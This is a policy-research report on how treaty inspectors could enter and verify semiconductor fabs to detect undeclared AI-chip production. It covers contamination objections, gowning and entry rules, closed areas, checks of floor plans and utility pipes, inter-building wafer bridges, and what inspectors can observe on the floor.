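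Static charge on a surface attracts particles, a spark can destroy a circuit or a lithography mask, and the electrical noise from a spark can make a tool lock up or misread a sensor. Cleanroom suits therefore usually contain some conductive fibre. The reusable suits that Romano and colleagues tested were 1% antistatic material. An inspector wearing the fab's own suit should pose no more static risk than an employee, but carrying a radio or other transmitter could cause problems, because ASHRAE also lists wireless communication as a source of interference.

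Vibration matters most in lithography, where the machine has to line up each new layer with those below it. ASHRAE notes that designers keep lithography areas apart from the rest of the fab and put sensitive tools on isolated pedestals rather than directly on the raised floor. Footsteps should therefore have little effect, although leaning on a machine might disturb it. A fab that lets its technicians walk past a lithography tool would struggle to explain why an inspector could not do the same.

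### Has anyone measured the harm?

Little public evidence connects people in a modern fab to a measured loss of yield. *Strategic Deployment of Effective and Efficient Methodological Controls of Foreign Material Interference* (2025), from a production site with a class 1,000 cleanroom (about ISO class 6), is typical of how the industry treats the subject. It lists people and materials entering the room as significant contamination risks. That is enough to justify a gowning rule, but not to estimate how many dies would be lost if one more person entered.

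Fabs guard their yield figures closely, so there may be losses that have not been published. The effect of people is also hard to isolate, because a wafer goes through thousands of steps and the tools produce particles of their own. In drug manufacturing, having more particles in the room does not necessarily mean having more in the product. Whyte and Hejab cite experiments in which very large changes in the airborne count had no measurable effect on the number of particles in the medicine, because those came from the containers and stoppers. Wafers are far more delicate than bottles of fluid, but fabs also keep them better enclosed.

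Fabs already inspect wafers for particles throughout production, so an agreement could begin with trial visits. The fab could settle much of the question by comparing defects on wafers that passed through the area before, during and after each visit. A fab that then claimed damage would have to show a change in its own measurements. On the present evidence, six trained people in proper suits who keep away from open tools would probably have no detectable effect on yield.

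### When is contamination a good reason to refuse?

Other inspectors have faced the same objection. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories that make sterile drugs, where contamination can kill patients. The FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device Inspection* (2024) allows a company to keep an investigator out of a sterile area until the investigator follows the company's documented gowning procedures, and to require precautions before entry to other controlled areas.

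The FDA may treat it as obstruction if a company closes a working area until some future date without a reasonable explanation, stops production so that investigators cannot watch it, or gives them unreasonably little time to look. The factory's products can then legally count as adulterated, even if nothing is physically wrong with them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons, strikes a similar balance between states. Under its *Verification Annex*, inspectors must obey a site's safety rules, including those that protect "controlled environments", and must disturb the plant as little as possible, but they have a right to unimpeded access and choose what to inspect. Representatives of the inspected state may accompany them but may not delay them, and the site's briefing on arrival may last no more than three hours. Under the annex, the risk of contamination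 can justify controls on how inspectors behave, but it gives the site no general right to keep them out.

Applied to a fab, these precedents support some refusals and count against others:

| The fab's objection | Is it sound? |
|---|---|
| The inspector is not properly gowned, or is wearing make-up | Yes, until the inspector complies |
| A tool is open for maintenance | Yes, for the space around that tool until technicians close it |
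| One inspector sheds too many particles or has just smoked | Yes, but only against that person |
| Six people are too many for a small bay | Sometimes; they can go in two at a time |
| The inspector wants to open a pod in the aisle | Yes, but the fab could open it at a load port |
| The particle count is too high today | Only if the fab is also keeping its own staff out |
| No outsider may enter the cleanroom | No |

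Requests to open a pod matter most for finding an undeclared run, because the inspector may need to see the wafers. Opening a pod in the aisle would expose up to 25 wafers to the room's air, and a fab would be right to refuse. But fabs open pods at load ports all day without exposing the wafers to that air, so contamination doesn't justify refusing every request to look inside.

A workable rule would let a fab exclude an inspector on contamination grounds only if it would also exclude one of its own engineers who was in the same condition and had no work to do there. The fab would have to write the restriction down before it knew of the visit, and lift it as soon as the cause had gone. If the objection concerned one person, another inspector could go in. Whyte and Hejab describe a similar case, in which a worker who had been in a cleanroom for some time suddenly began to shed unusual numbers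 of bacteria, and the site withdrew him while others carried on.

An owner could try to get around this by writing needlessly strict rules for everyone, but this would be expensive because it would also slow down its own technicians and equipment makers' service engineers. A long training requirement would be easier to abuse, since staff would already have completed the training. The FDA accepts missing safety training as a possible reason to bar an investigator from an area, so a fab agreement would need to let inspectors qualify well before any visit.

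Even a justified delay could give a cheating state time to move pods. The simulated fab in Gu and colleagues' study handled at least one transport task a second. At that rate, the system could move the 160 extra pods in the earlier Fab 52 example in under three minutes. In the three hours that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for a briefing, it could make 10,800 moves, more than the number of pods in the building. Whenever a fab closes an area, it should therefore have to record every pod that enters or leaves until the inspectors get in. Inspectors could not rely fully on that record, because the fab's own software produces it, but they would have reason to ask about a gap or a sudden burst of traffic.

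Repeated refusals are stronger evidence of concealment than a single one. If honest maintenance closes a particular bay 5% of the time, the chance that it would be closed for maintenance on three randomly chosen days is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Real closures can last for weeks, so the visits would have to be far enough apart to be independent. The agreement would also have to specify the response to repeated refusals. The FDA can act against a company's products, and a chip agreement could similarly treat wafers from a bay that stays closed without good reason as undeclared until inspectors have seen the bay.

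## How does an inspector get onto the floor, and what may they carry?

An inspector at a fab must clear security, attend a safety briefing and dress in a gowning room before seeing any tools. No agreement has yet set entry rules for such inspectors, so the best guide is what fabs and research cleanrooms require of contractors and other visitors. Most of these rules have good reasons, but every step takes time, and the fab's staff control each one.

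### From the gate to the gowning room

NY Creates (2025), which runs the Albany NanoTech Complex, a large research fab in New York State, asks visitors for an original passport or US identity document at every visit. Anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident also needs a background clearance. The host must request it at least ten business days ahead, and it lasts a year. South Korean chipmakers turn away visitors without a reservation, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Warning Triggered by Camera Shutter Detection*.

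Under rules like these, foreign inspectors could never make a surprise visit. An agreement could allow them by having each fab clear named inspectors in advance and renew the clearances every year. Fabs also have some flexibility. NY Creates can waive parts of its policy for a meeting that has political implications or could cause a financial loss if it were not held in person.

An inspector could not sign the usual confidentiality terms. TSMC's *承攬商環安衛藍皮書* (2020), its safety handbook for contractors, requires outsiders to sign a confidentiality undertaking. TSMC treats a leak as serious if the information goes to a third party unconnected with its business or could harm the company. Telling a treaty body that the fab was making undeclared chips could meet both conditions, and the penalties include a permanent ban, a fine and possibly a lawsuit. Inspectors would need separate terms that protect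 them when they report a violation and punish them if they pass on a process recipe. They could sign these once, on appointment, instead of negotiating at the gate.

The safety training a newcomer needs depends on how the fab classifies them. Microchip Technology's *Fab 4 Contractor Safety and Environmental Manual* (2022), written for a production fab in Oregon, classifies inspectors from regulatory agencies as visitors. An employee has to accompany them, and the safety department is responsible for their protection. Contractors have to watch a safety video and sign an agreement before they get a badge.

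Entering as a visitor is quicker, but not every site allows it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology bars visitors from its research cleanroom and offers them a half-hour tour past the windows instead, according to *The CNST NanoFab Safety Manual* (2026). Treaty inspectors would therefore do better to qualify the way contractors do.

The training is short. The Colorado School of Mines (2023) allows about 30 minutes for its cleanroom training, including tests. NIST runs a guided walk of about two hours and an online course with 40 questions, and users must get 90% of them right. At TSMC, a contractor can watch a video, pass a written test and collect a one-month permit on the same day, but must pass another test to enter the cleanroom.

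Timetables can add more delay than the training does. NIST offers its walk once a week, usually on Monday morning. TSMC's permit desk is open from 8:30 to 17:30 on weekdays, so an untrained inspector who arrived on a Friday evening would wait up to 63 hours. At Intel's Oregon site, each fab area has its own set of courses, according to Intel's *Supplier Training*.

Inspectors could do all this before any visit if the fabs accepted the results for long enough. Intel's *EHS Minimum Performance Requirements* (2019) requires construction contractors to repeat the safety orientation if they have not worked on an Intel project for 12 months. NIST requires its online course every year, and NY Creates' *Contractor Resources* sets the limit at two years away from the site. A yearly refresher would satisfy all three.

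### What could hurt an inspector?

Some gases in a fab are poisonous, and others, such as the silane used in some deposition tools, can catch fire on contact with air. At Microchip Technology's fab, sensors shut off a gas line and sound an alarm when the concentration passes twice the limit for long-term exposure. Anyone nearby has to walk away from the alarm until they reach an area where none is sounding. An inspector who doesn't know this, or doesn't understand an evacuation announcement, is a danger to themselves and to anyone who goes back for them. Intel (2022) requires suppliers to ensure that workers who don't speak English can understand its training, warning signs and evacuation announcements.

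Dangerous liquids can be hard to recognise. Some strong acids look like water, and burns from hydrofluoric acid may cause no symptoms for several hours. Microchip therefore tells people to treat any unknown liquid as hazardous and, after contact, to rinse for at least 15 minutes without waiting for pain. Lasers inside lithography and measuring tools are mainly a risk when technicians have the covers open.

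The overhead vehicles matter more to inspectors than to most visitors, because an inspector would want to stand at the load ports, where hoists lower pods. TSMC has separate rules for working near the tracks and for openings in the raised floor.

These hazards are a good reason to require an escort who knows the building, but a weaker reason to let the escort choose the route or set the pace. Fabs never stop running, so it would be hard to believe one that claimed it had nobody free to escort a team at night. Microchip, for example, keeps an emergency team on site around the clock. A fair rule would require the fab to supply an escort at any hour, and two if the inspectors wanted to split up.

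Alarms are more awkward because inspectors would have to leave with everyone else, and it would be foolish to refuse. TSMC clears the affected area for a gas leak, and even for an unexplained smell around a tool. But inspectors could ask for the gas sensors' records afterwards and return to the same place as soon as the emergency team reopened it.

### Gowning

Cleanrooms agree on the general method, which is to cover the dirtiest parts first and keep the clean suit off the floor. A full sequence, put together from NY Creates's *Cleanroom Protocol Requirements* (2024) and the NIST and TSMC rules, looks like this:

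1. Remove make-up and perfume, and leave coats, phones and other belongings in a locker.
2. Clean the soles of the shoes with a brush or vacuum, then step on a sticky mat.
3. Put on shoe covers, gloves, a hairnet and a mask, with a beard cover if needed.
4. Put on the hood, then the coverall, with the hood tucked into the collar.
5. Pull boots over the legs of the coverall, and put on safety glasses.
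6. Check in a mirror that no hair or clothing shows, and fasten the badge outside the suit.
7. Stand in the air shower, a small chamber that blows loose particles off the suit, and walk slowly onto the floor.

Gowning procedures vary between cleanrooms. Teimouri and Malhotra's *AggieFab Gowning Procedure* (2021) describes a Texas A&M University cleanroom where people sit on a bench to put on each boot and swing that foot over to the clean side. Stanford Nanofabrication Facility's *Cleanroom Entry* makes the mask optional, and also the boots for anyone who won't use the chemical benches. The University of Arizona's *Non-Sterile Cleanroom Gowning Procedure* allows a second pair of gloves over the first. Neither Stanford nor NY Creates includes an air shower. An inspector might as well wear the fullest set of garments everywhere, since it takes a few minutes and removes an excuse for keeping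 them out.

Waiting times after smoking also differ. Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, requires a 30-minute wait in its general cleanroom rules, *中央研究院無塵室使用守則*. A second set of its rules, *微製程室使用辦法* (2018), requires the same wait and also bars people after hard exercise until they stop sweating. King Saud University's *Rules and Regulations* only forbid smoking immediately before entry. The cleanroom rules of TSMC and NY Creates ban cigarettes and lighters but give no waiting time. Thirty minutes seems reasonable for an agreement to adopt, and a first-time visitor could spend it in the safety induction.

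Production fabs add electronic checks that universities mostly lack. At TSMC, a contractor goes through face recognition, swipes a badge to enter the gowning area, and passes a gate that reads a radio tag. If the records don't match, the gate signals that the person must change suits. The contractor then has 15 minutes to swipe again before the air shower, or the system cancels their access. These checks run on the fab's own database, where a deliberate block would look much like a technical fault. Guards should therefore be able to let an inspector through manually, and both sides should sign a note of what went wrong.

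### Paper, phones and cameras

Ordinary paper sheds fibres, and pencils and erasers leave dust, so cleanrooms ban all three. Inspectors can write with a ballpoint pen in a cleanroom notebook, whose paper sheds far fewer particles. NY Creates forbids tearing even approved paper inside the cleanroom.

Other items must be wiped down before they enter the cleanroom. At Texas A&M, the owner unpacks the item in a corridor, wipes it with isopropyl alcohol, and moves it from bench to bench while gowning. NY Creates uses a mixture of 10% alcohol and 90% purified water. Pure alcohol can set off some of its ammonia and carbon monoxide sensors and might force an evacuation, so an inspector should use the fab's own wipes.

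A tablet with a smooth, sealed case can go through the same process. It could hold the declared floor plan and tool list, so the inspector wouldn't have to leaf through hundreds of entries while wearing gloves. But most tablets also contain a camera, a microphone and several radios.

Secrecy probably explains more of the restrictions on electronics than cleanliness does. NY Creates allows mobile phones in the cleanroom if people wear them outside their suits. TSMC bars contractors from bringing smartphones, smartwatches or memory sticks onto the site. Radio interference and static are still good reasons to limit electronics in particular areas. NY Creates requires everyone entering its mask area to have protection against static discharge, and inspectors would need it to check whether the masks match the declared products.

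Fabs control cameras with permits, stickers and sensors. NY Creates issues permits for dedicated work cameras, while NIST allows photographs with permission but no video. SK hynix, a Korean memory maker, covers phone cameras with stickers whose design it changes from time to time, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Sites with Strict Security*. Some Korean companies have also installed sensors meant to detect a hidden camera's shutter. During an inspection, the fab's staff could take the pictures the inspector asks for, and both sides could review them before sealing a copy.

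Handwritten notes can also leak secrets. The Asia Business Daily reports that a former Samsung researcher copied 600 steps of a memory-chip process by hand into 12 notebooks and took them to a Chinese competitor. TSMC's staff must normally review any paper before it leaves a cleanroom. The company also seals the USB and network ports on visitors' laptops, and it lets maintenance laptops leave the cleanroom only after their disks have been formatted.

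Both measures would severely hamper an inspection. Formatting the disk would destroy the findings, and fab staff who read an inspector's notes would learn which pods or rooms the inspector suspected. TSMC's emergency procedure is a better model. When a contractor urgently needs to take a notebook out, TSMC's staff check it for secrets, then seal it in an envelope with a numbered strip while the contractor watches. An agreement could keep the seal without the staff review. Inspectors' notes would stay on site in a locked box, sealed by both sides, until a neutral official had removed any process secrets.

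### Whose instruments?

An inspector might want a camera, a tape measure, or a reader for the radio tags on pods. The fab will worry about what else a visiting device records. Turning off its camera or radio in software would not be enough. Samsung Knox (2026), Samsung's device-security business, warns that an attacker who controls the operating system can override such settings without the user noticing. Samsung has an interest in this warning because it sells a product to prevent such attacks, but the weakness is real. Removing the camera and radio is safer, and specialists can check afterwards that they are gone.

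If the fab supplies the device instead, the inspector has to worry that the fab has tampered with it. A doctored tag reader could show a declared product for every pod it scanned, including pods that held undeclared ones, and the inspector's list would show no discrepancy.

One remedy is to provide several identical devices and choose one at random for use, with both sides watching the draw. The side that did not supply them takes the others away and dismantles them. Suppose there are *n* devices, the supplier has altered *k* of them, and each examination has a probability *q* of exposing an altered one. If the examinations are independent, the chance that the inspection uses an altered device and nobody finds the others is:

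(*k* / *n*) × (1 − *q*)^(*k* − 1)

With ten devices and examinations that catch an altered device half the time, a cheat's best chance is 10%. If the examinations catch only one altered device in five, the best chance rises to about 20%, which the cheat gets by altering four or five. Both figures assume that the examinations succeed or fail independently. But specialists who miss a change in one device may well miss it in all of them, and a cheat who expects this would alter all ten. The draw also achieves nothing if someone can tamper with the chosen device later, so the device should stay in view during the visit and under a joint seal between visits.

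Simple tools reduce the problem. A tape measure stores nothing, and an inspector can check it against another. The inspector could test a tag reader by scanning a few pods whose contents they had already confirmed another way, but a reader programmed to misreport only certain tags would pass.

### From gate to floor in minutes

The figures in the table are estimates for a small party at a large fab, assuming that background clearance is complete and the fab cooperates. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Albany Nanotech Complex Visit Request*, a form for its tours at Albany, recommends arriving 10 to 15 minutes early for check-in. The induction figures follow the Colorado and NIST times, and TSMC's 15-minute limit is a guide to how long gowning should take. The other figures are guesses.

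| Step | First visit (estimated minutes) | Already inducted (estimated minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check, badge and meeting the escort | 15–25 | 10–15 |
| Confidentiality terms | 5–15 | 0 |
| Safety induction, or a short update on current hazards | 30–120 | 5–10 |
| Tests and activation of cleanroom access | 15–30 | 0 |
| Equipment check and storage of belongings | 10–30 | 5–15 |
| Walk to the gowning room | 5–10 | 5–10 |
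| Wiping in items and gowning | 15–25 | 10–15 |
| Air shower and final badge check | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| **Total** | **96–257** | **36–67** |

On a first visit, an inspector would therefore need between about an hour and a half and a little over four hours to reach the floor. An inspector who had already done the training would need roughly 35 to 70 minutes, or slightly less if sealed equipment were kept on site. An inspector with an office inside the building could start with the walk to the gowning room and reach the floor in 16 to 27 minutes.

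## Which parts of a fab could inspectors enter?

Reaching the cleanroom floor does not open the whole fab to an inspector. Fabs keep many of their own staff out of certain areas to prevent contamination, avoid accidents or protect secrets, and nobody can climb into a running tool. An agreement would need a list of closed areas, with a substitute for each. A plausible list might look like this:

| Area | Why it is closed | What an inspector outside would miss | Best substitute |
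|---|---|---|---|
| Copper area | Contamination | Wafers in the later part of their route | Entry at the end of the visit, or in a fresh suit and gloves |
| Gas and chemical rooms | Safety | Which supply lines lead out, and to where | A window, or entry with a gas technician |
| Interlocked transport zones | Safety | Pods on lifts and at transfer points | A view from behind the barrier |
| Stockers | Moving crane | Hundreds of stored pods | A window, with pods called out to the port |
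| Tool interiors | Running machinery | The wafers in process at that moment | Waiting at the load port |
| Mask storage | Secrecy | Which designs the fab can print | A cleared specialist |
| Development lines | Secrecy | Wafers that the fab reports as experiments | A pod count at the entrance, and a cleared specialist |
| Tools under confidentiality terms | Secrecy | Details of the mechanism, which inspectors seldom need | A view from the aisle |

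### Copper, gases and moving machinery

Inspectors could enter the area where a fab works with copper if they visited it last, or changed their gloves and suits before going back to the rest of the floor. The only danger is that they might carry copper out. Most of a chip's wiring is copper, but copper atoms spread quickly through hot silicon and can ruin transistors. Fabs therefore keep wafers at the transistor stage away from the tools, pods and gloves that handle copper. Many give copper work its own area and mark its pods with a different colour. Inspectors who stayed out of this area would miss wafers late in their route, when there is more of the pattern to check.

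Gas rooms hold cylinders of silane and toxic gases such as arsine. No wafers pass through these rooms, so an inspector would miss little by looking through a window. A gas technician could also take inspectors inside when nobody is changing a cylinder.

In an interlocked transport zone, lifts and cranes move pods behind a fence, and a switch cuts the power if someone opens the gate. An inspector at the fence can see most of what they would see inside.

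Stockers are more of a problem because a large one can hold several hundred pods, enough room for all 160 extra pods in the earlier Fab 52 example. An inspector could choose shelves at random and have the crane bring those pods to the stocker's manual port. Since the fab's software controls the crane, a second inspector should watch through the window to check that it goes to the right shelf.

Inspectors could look inside a stocker during scheduled maintenance, when its crane is still, but the fab would know the date and could move pods out beforehand. It would be better to let inspectors request a ten-minute stop at a stocker of their choice. This would delay some lots, but ten minutes is very little in a cycle time of three or four months.

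Wafers don't stay inside a tool for long. A lithography machine finishes each wafer within a minute or so, while a furnace may keep a batch for several hours. The wafers then return to their pods at the load port, where an inspector can wait for them. Technicians empty a tool before they open it for scheduled maintenance, so an inspector won't find wafers inside then but can confirm that a cabinet on the tool list contains the declared machine.

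### Masks, experiments and other secrets

Mask storage and development lines matter more than the other closed areas because they could conceal an entire undeclared run. In the earlier example, the AI accelerators recorded as phone processors would need their own masks, so an inspector who never saw the mask store would miss the most direct evidence of the false label.

An advanced product needs several dozen masks, each in its own case. An ordinary inspector could count the cases and compare their identifiers with the list of declared products without seeing any patterns, but this would not reveal a false identifier. A specialist cleared by both sides could compare a random selection of masks with the declared designs and report only whether they matched. The specialist would also need to know which masks were inside lithography machines during the visit, since a fab could hide incriminating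 masks there.

Companies use development lines to try out their next process, sometimes on the same tools that make their commercial products. The wafers follow unusual routes and often have no customer, so undeclared AI chips would be easy to pass off as experiments. If a fab that starts 40,000 wafers a month could exempt 2% of them as experiments, 800 wafers a month would escape inspection, enough for about 88,000 dies of 500 square millimetres. An agreement could cap the number of experimental wafers, have inspectors count the pods going in and out, and let a cleared specialist examine a sample. Where the line shares tools with ordinary production, it has no separate entrance at which to count pods, so inspectors would have to rely on the cap and the sample.

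Some tools are secret because the maker is testing a new model, or because a customer has paid for a private process. The inspector rarely needs to see the secret part, because the tool's type, position and traffic are visible from the aisle. The fab can cover any screen or open panel that would reveal it.

If an inspection required looking inside a tool, the toolmaker's own engineers would be obvious candidates, since they already know the design. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, recommends a similar role for toolmakers in export controls. They would have to inspect Chinese fabs routinely to verify that their machines were making only unrestricted products.

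Many of these engineers are already on site. McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, told Congress that toolmakers from countries allied with the United States still had staff at advanced Chinese fabs. But they would be inspecting their employers' customers. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that between 2022 and 2024, four of the five largest toolmakers earned 45% of their combined Chinese revenue from companies that are now under US restrictions. A treaty body should therefore choose and pay the specialists, and avoid any engineer whose employer would lose a large order if the inspection went badly.

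### Does the floor plan match the building?

A list of closed areas is useful only if the floor plan shows every room. Baker proposes finding secret rooms in fabs through design information verification, a method the IAEA uses at nuclear plants. States give the agency floor plans and other details of each plant, and inspectors compare these with the building by looking around, measuring lengths and studying satellite images. Sometimes they also use equipment that can detect alterations to a room or hidden spaces underground. They do this during and after construction, partly to ensure that the design does not make cheating easy and partly to get an accurate map for planning later visits.

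Inspectors could look for hidden space by comparing a building's outside dimensions with the measurements of its rooms, though Baker does not work out this procedure for a fab. Suppose a building is 250 m long and 150 m wide. Inspectors measure every room along its length, add the thickness of the walls, and get 246 m. The missing 4 m could be a strip of 600 square metres. That is enough for about 20 tools at roughly 27 square metres each, including aisles, an estimate based on Intel's figures for its Oregon factories and its typical number of tools. A laser measure is accurate to a few millimetres, so a 4 m gap is unlikely to be a measurement error.

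A cheating operator would more likely declare a false purpose for a real room. For example, the plan might label a room full of etching tools as a storeroom. Baker suggests that data centre owners declare what each room is for, and the same rule would help in a fab. Inspectors would then have to enter every room at least once, including storerooms, to check its declared purpose.

Inspectors need to revisit empty space because it can later be turned into a cleanroom. Stantec's *Building 39 Central Utility Plant Building 51X* describes a project that converted unfinished space inside an existing building into a class 5 cleanroom of 5,017 square metres. At the density of Intel's factories, that would be enough for about 185 tools. Satellite images might have shown deliveries, but the building's outline need not have changed. An agreement should require the owner to report such work before it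 begins.

Inspectors can verify a fab's plans most easily during construction, while the walls are still open. But almost all the fabs that matter in the first years of an agreement would already exist, so inspectors would need other drawings to compare with the owner's. Plans the owner filed earlier with the fire service or building authority would be useful, because they date from before there was a reason to lie to inspectors. In a cheating state, the authorities might alter those plans too, so they can support inspectors' measurements but not replace them.

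### Following the pipes

A hidden production room would need pumps, pipes and exhaust lines below it, so inspectors can also check the plan from the sub-fab. A fab normally labels these lines, and it marks positions on each floor with the same grid of letters and numbers. If a warm, running pump connects to a pipe that rises where the plan shows a storeroom, inspectors have reason to ask the fab's operator for an explanation.

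The pipes also give some idea of what a tool does. Fabs usually collect waste water containing copper separately, so a copper drain below a supposedly copper-free bay would contradict the declaration. Gas lines help to distinguish an etching tool from one that deposits a film. (Their gauges might also reveal part of a process recipe, and the fab could reasonably cover them.)

Walking the whole sub-fab is practical. If it covers about 32,000 square metres, as the Oregon figures suggest for one factory, and inspectors walk in lanes 5 m apart, the route is about 6.5 km. At a slow 2 km an hour, a pair of inspectors would need a little over three hours. Walking every lane is better than checking connections at random, because the utility lines serving a hidden room would be close together and a random check could miss them. Contamination is not a good reason to refuse entry, since staff work there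 without full cleanroom suits.

The sub-fab is a good place to look for undeclared tools and rooms but a poor one to look for extra wafers or false product labels, because a pump serves a tool in the same way whether or not its wafers are declared. Inspectors could still miss some measuring tools, which need little more than electricity and may leave no obvious trace in the sub-fab. An unused connection proves nothing, since capped pipes are common where a fab expects to add tools.

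Supplies can also come from outside the building. At the site Stantec describes, an enclosed trestle carries services from a separate utility plant and has room for gases that ignite on contact with air. A hidden room could draw on a neighbour's utility plant in the same way. Inspectors who find a large pipe passing through an outside wall should be able to follow it to its other end, even if that is in a building the agreement does not otherwise cover.

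### Two SMIC buildings and a bridge

Wafers can also pass through an outside wall. *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, a SemiAnalysis article by Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), describes two neighbouring fabs owned by SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. One makes advanced chips, including AI processors, and is on the US Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send it American equipment. The other officially runs only older processes and can import many tools that its neighbour cannot. An automated overhead track, known as a wafer bridge, connects them. Patel and colleagues argue that, for production purposes, the two buildings form one continuous cleanroom and are effectively one fab.

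If SMIC sends wafers from the restricted building across the bridge to an etching tool it bought for older products, the tool stays in the building named in its export papers, and an official who checked its serial number would find it there. An inspector confined to the restricted building would count too few etching tools and might underestimate how many advanced wafers the company could make.

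Patel and colleagues infer that the two buildings share tools because the track between them makes sharing possible, and they doubt that nothing crosses it. Their suspicion is reasonable, but the track's existence does not show which wafers have crossed it.

There seems to be no independent public confirmation of the bridge. A week after the SemiAnalysis article appeared, McCaul (2024), then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, repeated the claim in a letter to the US Commerce Department and identified the restricted fab as SMIC South. His only source for the bridge was that article. He also took SMIC South's progress with 7-nanometre chips as a sign that it was getting American equipment in breach of export licences. McGuire offers another explanation for the progress, that Dutch and Japanese companies could still supply and service tools there. His testimony does not mention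 the bridge.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), which administers US export controls, issued a warning about buildings connected in a way that lets chip production spread across them. If one building makes advanced chips, the connected buildings count as a single facility for licensing, unless the exporter can show that the building receiving the equipment does not make such chips. The warning closely fits the SMIC case and may have been a response to it, but it names no company and does not confirm what SMIC built.

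Such links are common in the industry. *Connecting Two Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities*, by the engineering firm SSOE, describes a "cleanlink" with more than 2.5 miles (4 km) of overhead track, which carries wafers directly from a tool in one building to a tool in another. The construction company Sundt built three raised corridors, totalling over half a mile (800 m), so that two fab locations could make wafers jointly. JE Dunn's *Confidential Semiconductor Manufacturing Client* describes a raised cleanroom link of 50,000 square feet (4,600 square metres) between three existing fabs. Sundt and JE Dunn do not name their clients, so some of these projects may be on the same site.

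A bridge is therefore not evidence of cheating. But Sundt and JE Dunn both say that the fabs kept running while they worked, so an owner could add a link after the first inspection without a production halt that would alert inspectors. Satellites should be able to spot a new raised corridor, but a tunnel would be harder to see.

### Where should the boundary lie?

The boundary of the declared fab should follow the routes that wafers can take. Every building that a pod can reach by track would count as part of the fab, whatever products the owner says it makes and whichever subsidiary owns it. If the boundary instead followed the owner's names for its buildings, a company could put the declared tools on one side and the useful spare capacity on the other.

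The American warning offers a sensible default, which is to treat connected buildings as one until someone shows they are separate. A fab owner could earn an exemption by removing a section of track and letting inspectors seal the opening. The missile factories monitored under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had a comparable rule. Baker notes that the rule banned open underground passages leading out of the site and made blocked ones subject to examination.

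Software records can also reveal connections between buildings. A patent application on USPTO.report describes a way to send wafers over a bridge between two separate transport systems in a chip foundry. Each system can keep its own control software, with a central production system above both. Inspectors should therefore ask for the central system's records, since one building's records might show only that a pod of wafers had left.

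Inspectors who checked only the tracks and software would still not catch every transfer of wafers between buildings. Patel and colleagues point to Pengjin High-Tech, a company without US restrictions that was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a restricted chipmaker. Wafers can cross a street in sealed carriers. At the site SSOE describes, staff used both buildings before the link was built, although this took complex and time-consuming measures. Where neighbouring fabs share owners or customers, inspectors would need the right to examine carriers at the doors and to visit the other building if they found unexplained traffic.

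Patel and colleagues draw the more drastic conclusion that governments should treat all fabs in China as interchangeable and assume they cannot control how a tool is used once it is in the country. That makes sense for export controls, because American officials have had so little access. McCaul complained that they had essentially no way to verify where equipment went, and asked for checks at every SMIC site. Inspectors allowed at both ends of a bridge would be in a much better position to verify that.

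Including a mature fab, however, could double the floor space to inspect and expose the secrets of customers whose products the agreement does not limit. The owner might prefer to leave that building outside the boundary and let inspectors count pods on the bridge. Whether counting would work depends on how much ordinary traffic the bridge carries. An undeclared run of 1,000 wafers a month fills 40 pods. If each pod made 30 round trips during production, the run would add about 80 crossings a day, which would be easy to miss among thousands. If the agreement allowed no traffic, any pod on the bridge would be a violation. The owner should therefore have to close the bridge to keep the mature fab outside the boundary, or else accept inspectors in both buildings.

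## What could a person standing in a running fab observe?

The right to enter every connected building is useful only if inspectors can learn something there. They could see plenty in a running fab, but an agreement would limit wafers, which are almost always inside a pod or a tool.

In 2025, Intel took more than 180 journalists and analysts through its Arizona fab, in groups of five or six, to show them its new 18A process in production. Jon Peddie Research, a market-research firm that took part, reported seeing tools moving and lots in transit, and concluded that 18A was real. That was correct, but the visitors could see only that the fab was running, and had to rely on Intel's statement that the pods held 18A wafers.

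An inspector without special help would be in much the same position. The table sorts a fab's contents by what an inspector would need in order to see them.

| Plainly visible | Visible with help | Not visible |
|---|---|---|
| Type, maker and number of tools | Pod identifiers, with a tag reader | Circuit features |
| Empty positions and new tools | Screens, with someone to explain the codes | The design on the wafer |
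| Status lights | The number marked on each wafer, once a machine has opened the pod | The purpose of a lot |
| Pod traffic | The size of the dies, also once the pod is open | What the finished chip can do |

### Tools, lights and traffic

Tools are the easiest things to identify. Most have the maker's name on the front, and the large ones have distinctive shapes. Intel seems to assume that visitors can recognise them, since it warned TechFinitive's reporter twice in writing and several times aloud not to name any machine. Tools can also be identified from video. Fudzilla, a technology news site, reports that TSMC's footage of its Arizona fab shows a Twinscan NXE, an EUV machine from the Dutch company ASML.

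Lighting is another clue to what a bay is used for. Lithography areas have yellow light because shorter wavelengths would expose the resist, as Tom's Hardware explains. An inspector who saw yellow lamps over a bay that the plan shows as an etching area would have reason to ask about them.

At 30 seconds a tool, two inspectors working together would need ten hours to check all 1,200 tools in a typical Intel fab against the declared list. This would identify each machine, but not necessarily its capacity. Two generations of the same machine can look alike but process different numbers of wafers an hour, so inspectors should read the model plate. Many etching and deposition tools consist of a common frame with several process chambers attached, so inspectors should also count the chambers.

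Inspectors also need to know what has changed since the last visit. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) describes how the IAEA handles this problem in uranium enrichment plants. Its inspectors walk through the centrifuge halls and compare the pipework with albums of reference photographs, which stay at the plant between visits in an enclosure that both sides have sealed. The inspectors do not need to see inside the centrifuges, because an operator trying to make weapons-grade uranium might reconnect the groups of centrifuges or add equipment for feeding and withdrawing material, and either change could be visible from outside.

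Photo albums like those IAEA inspectors use would work well for a fab's tools. An inspector could compare the room with the last photographs and see that a machine now fills a position that was empty. IAEA inspectors can also wipe surfaces for traces of highly enriched uranium, but a fab offers no equivalent test, because an undeclared wafer leaves the same traces as a declared one.

Most tools also have a column of coloured lights that shows staff whether the tool is running, waiting or faulty. An inspector could count the lights to get a rough idea of how busy the fab is, but idle tools are normal. *Modeling and Exploratory Analysis of Discrete Event Simulations* (2025) describes a simulated fab in which removing seven of the twelve machines at one step did not slow production. A real fab with that much slack at a step could process extra wafers there without looking unusually busy.

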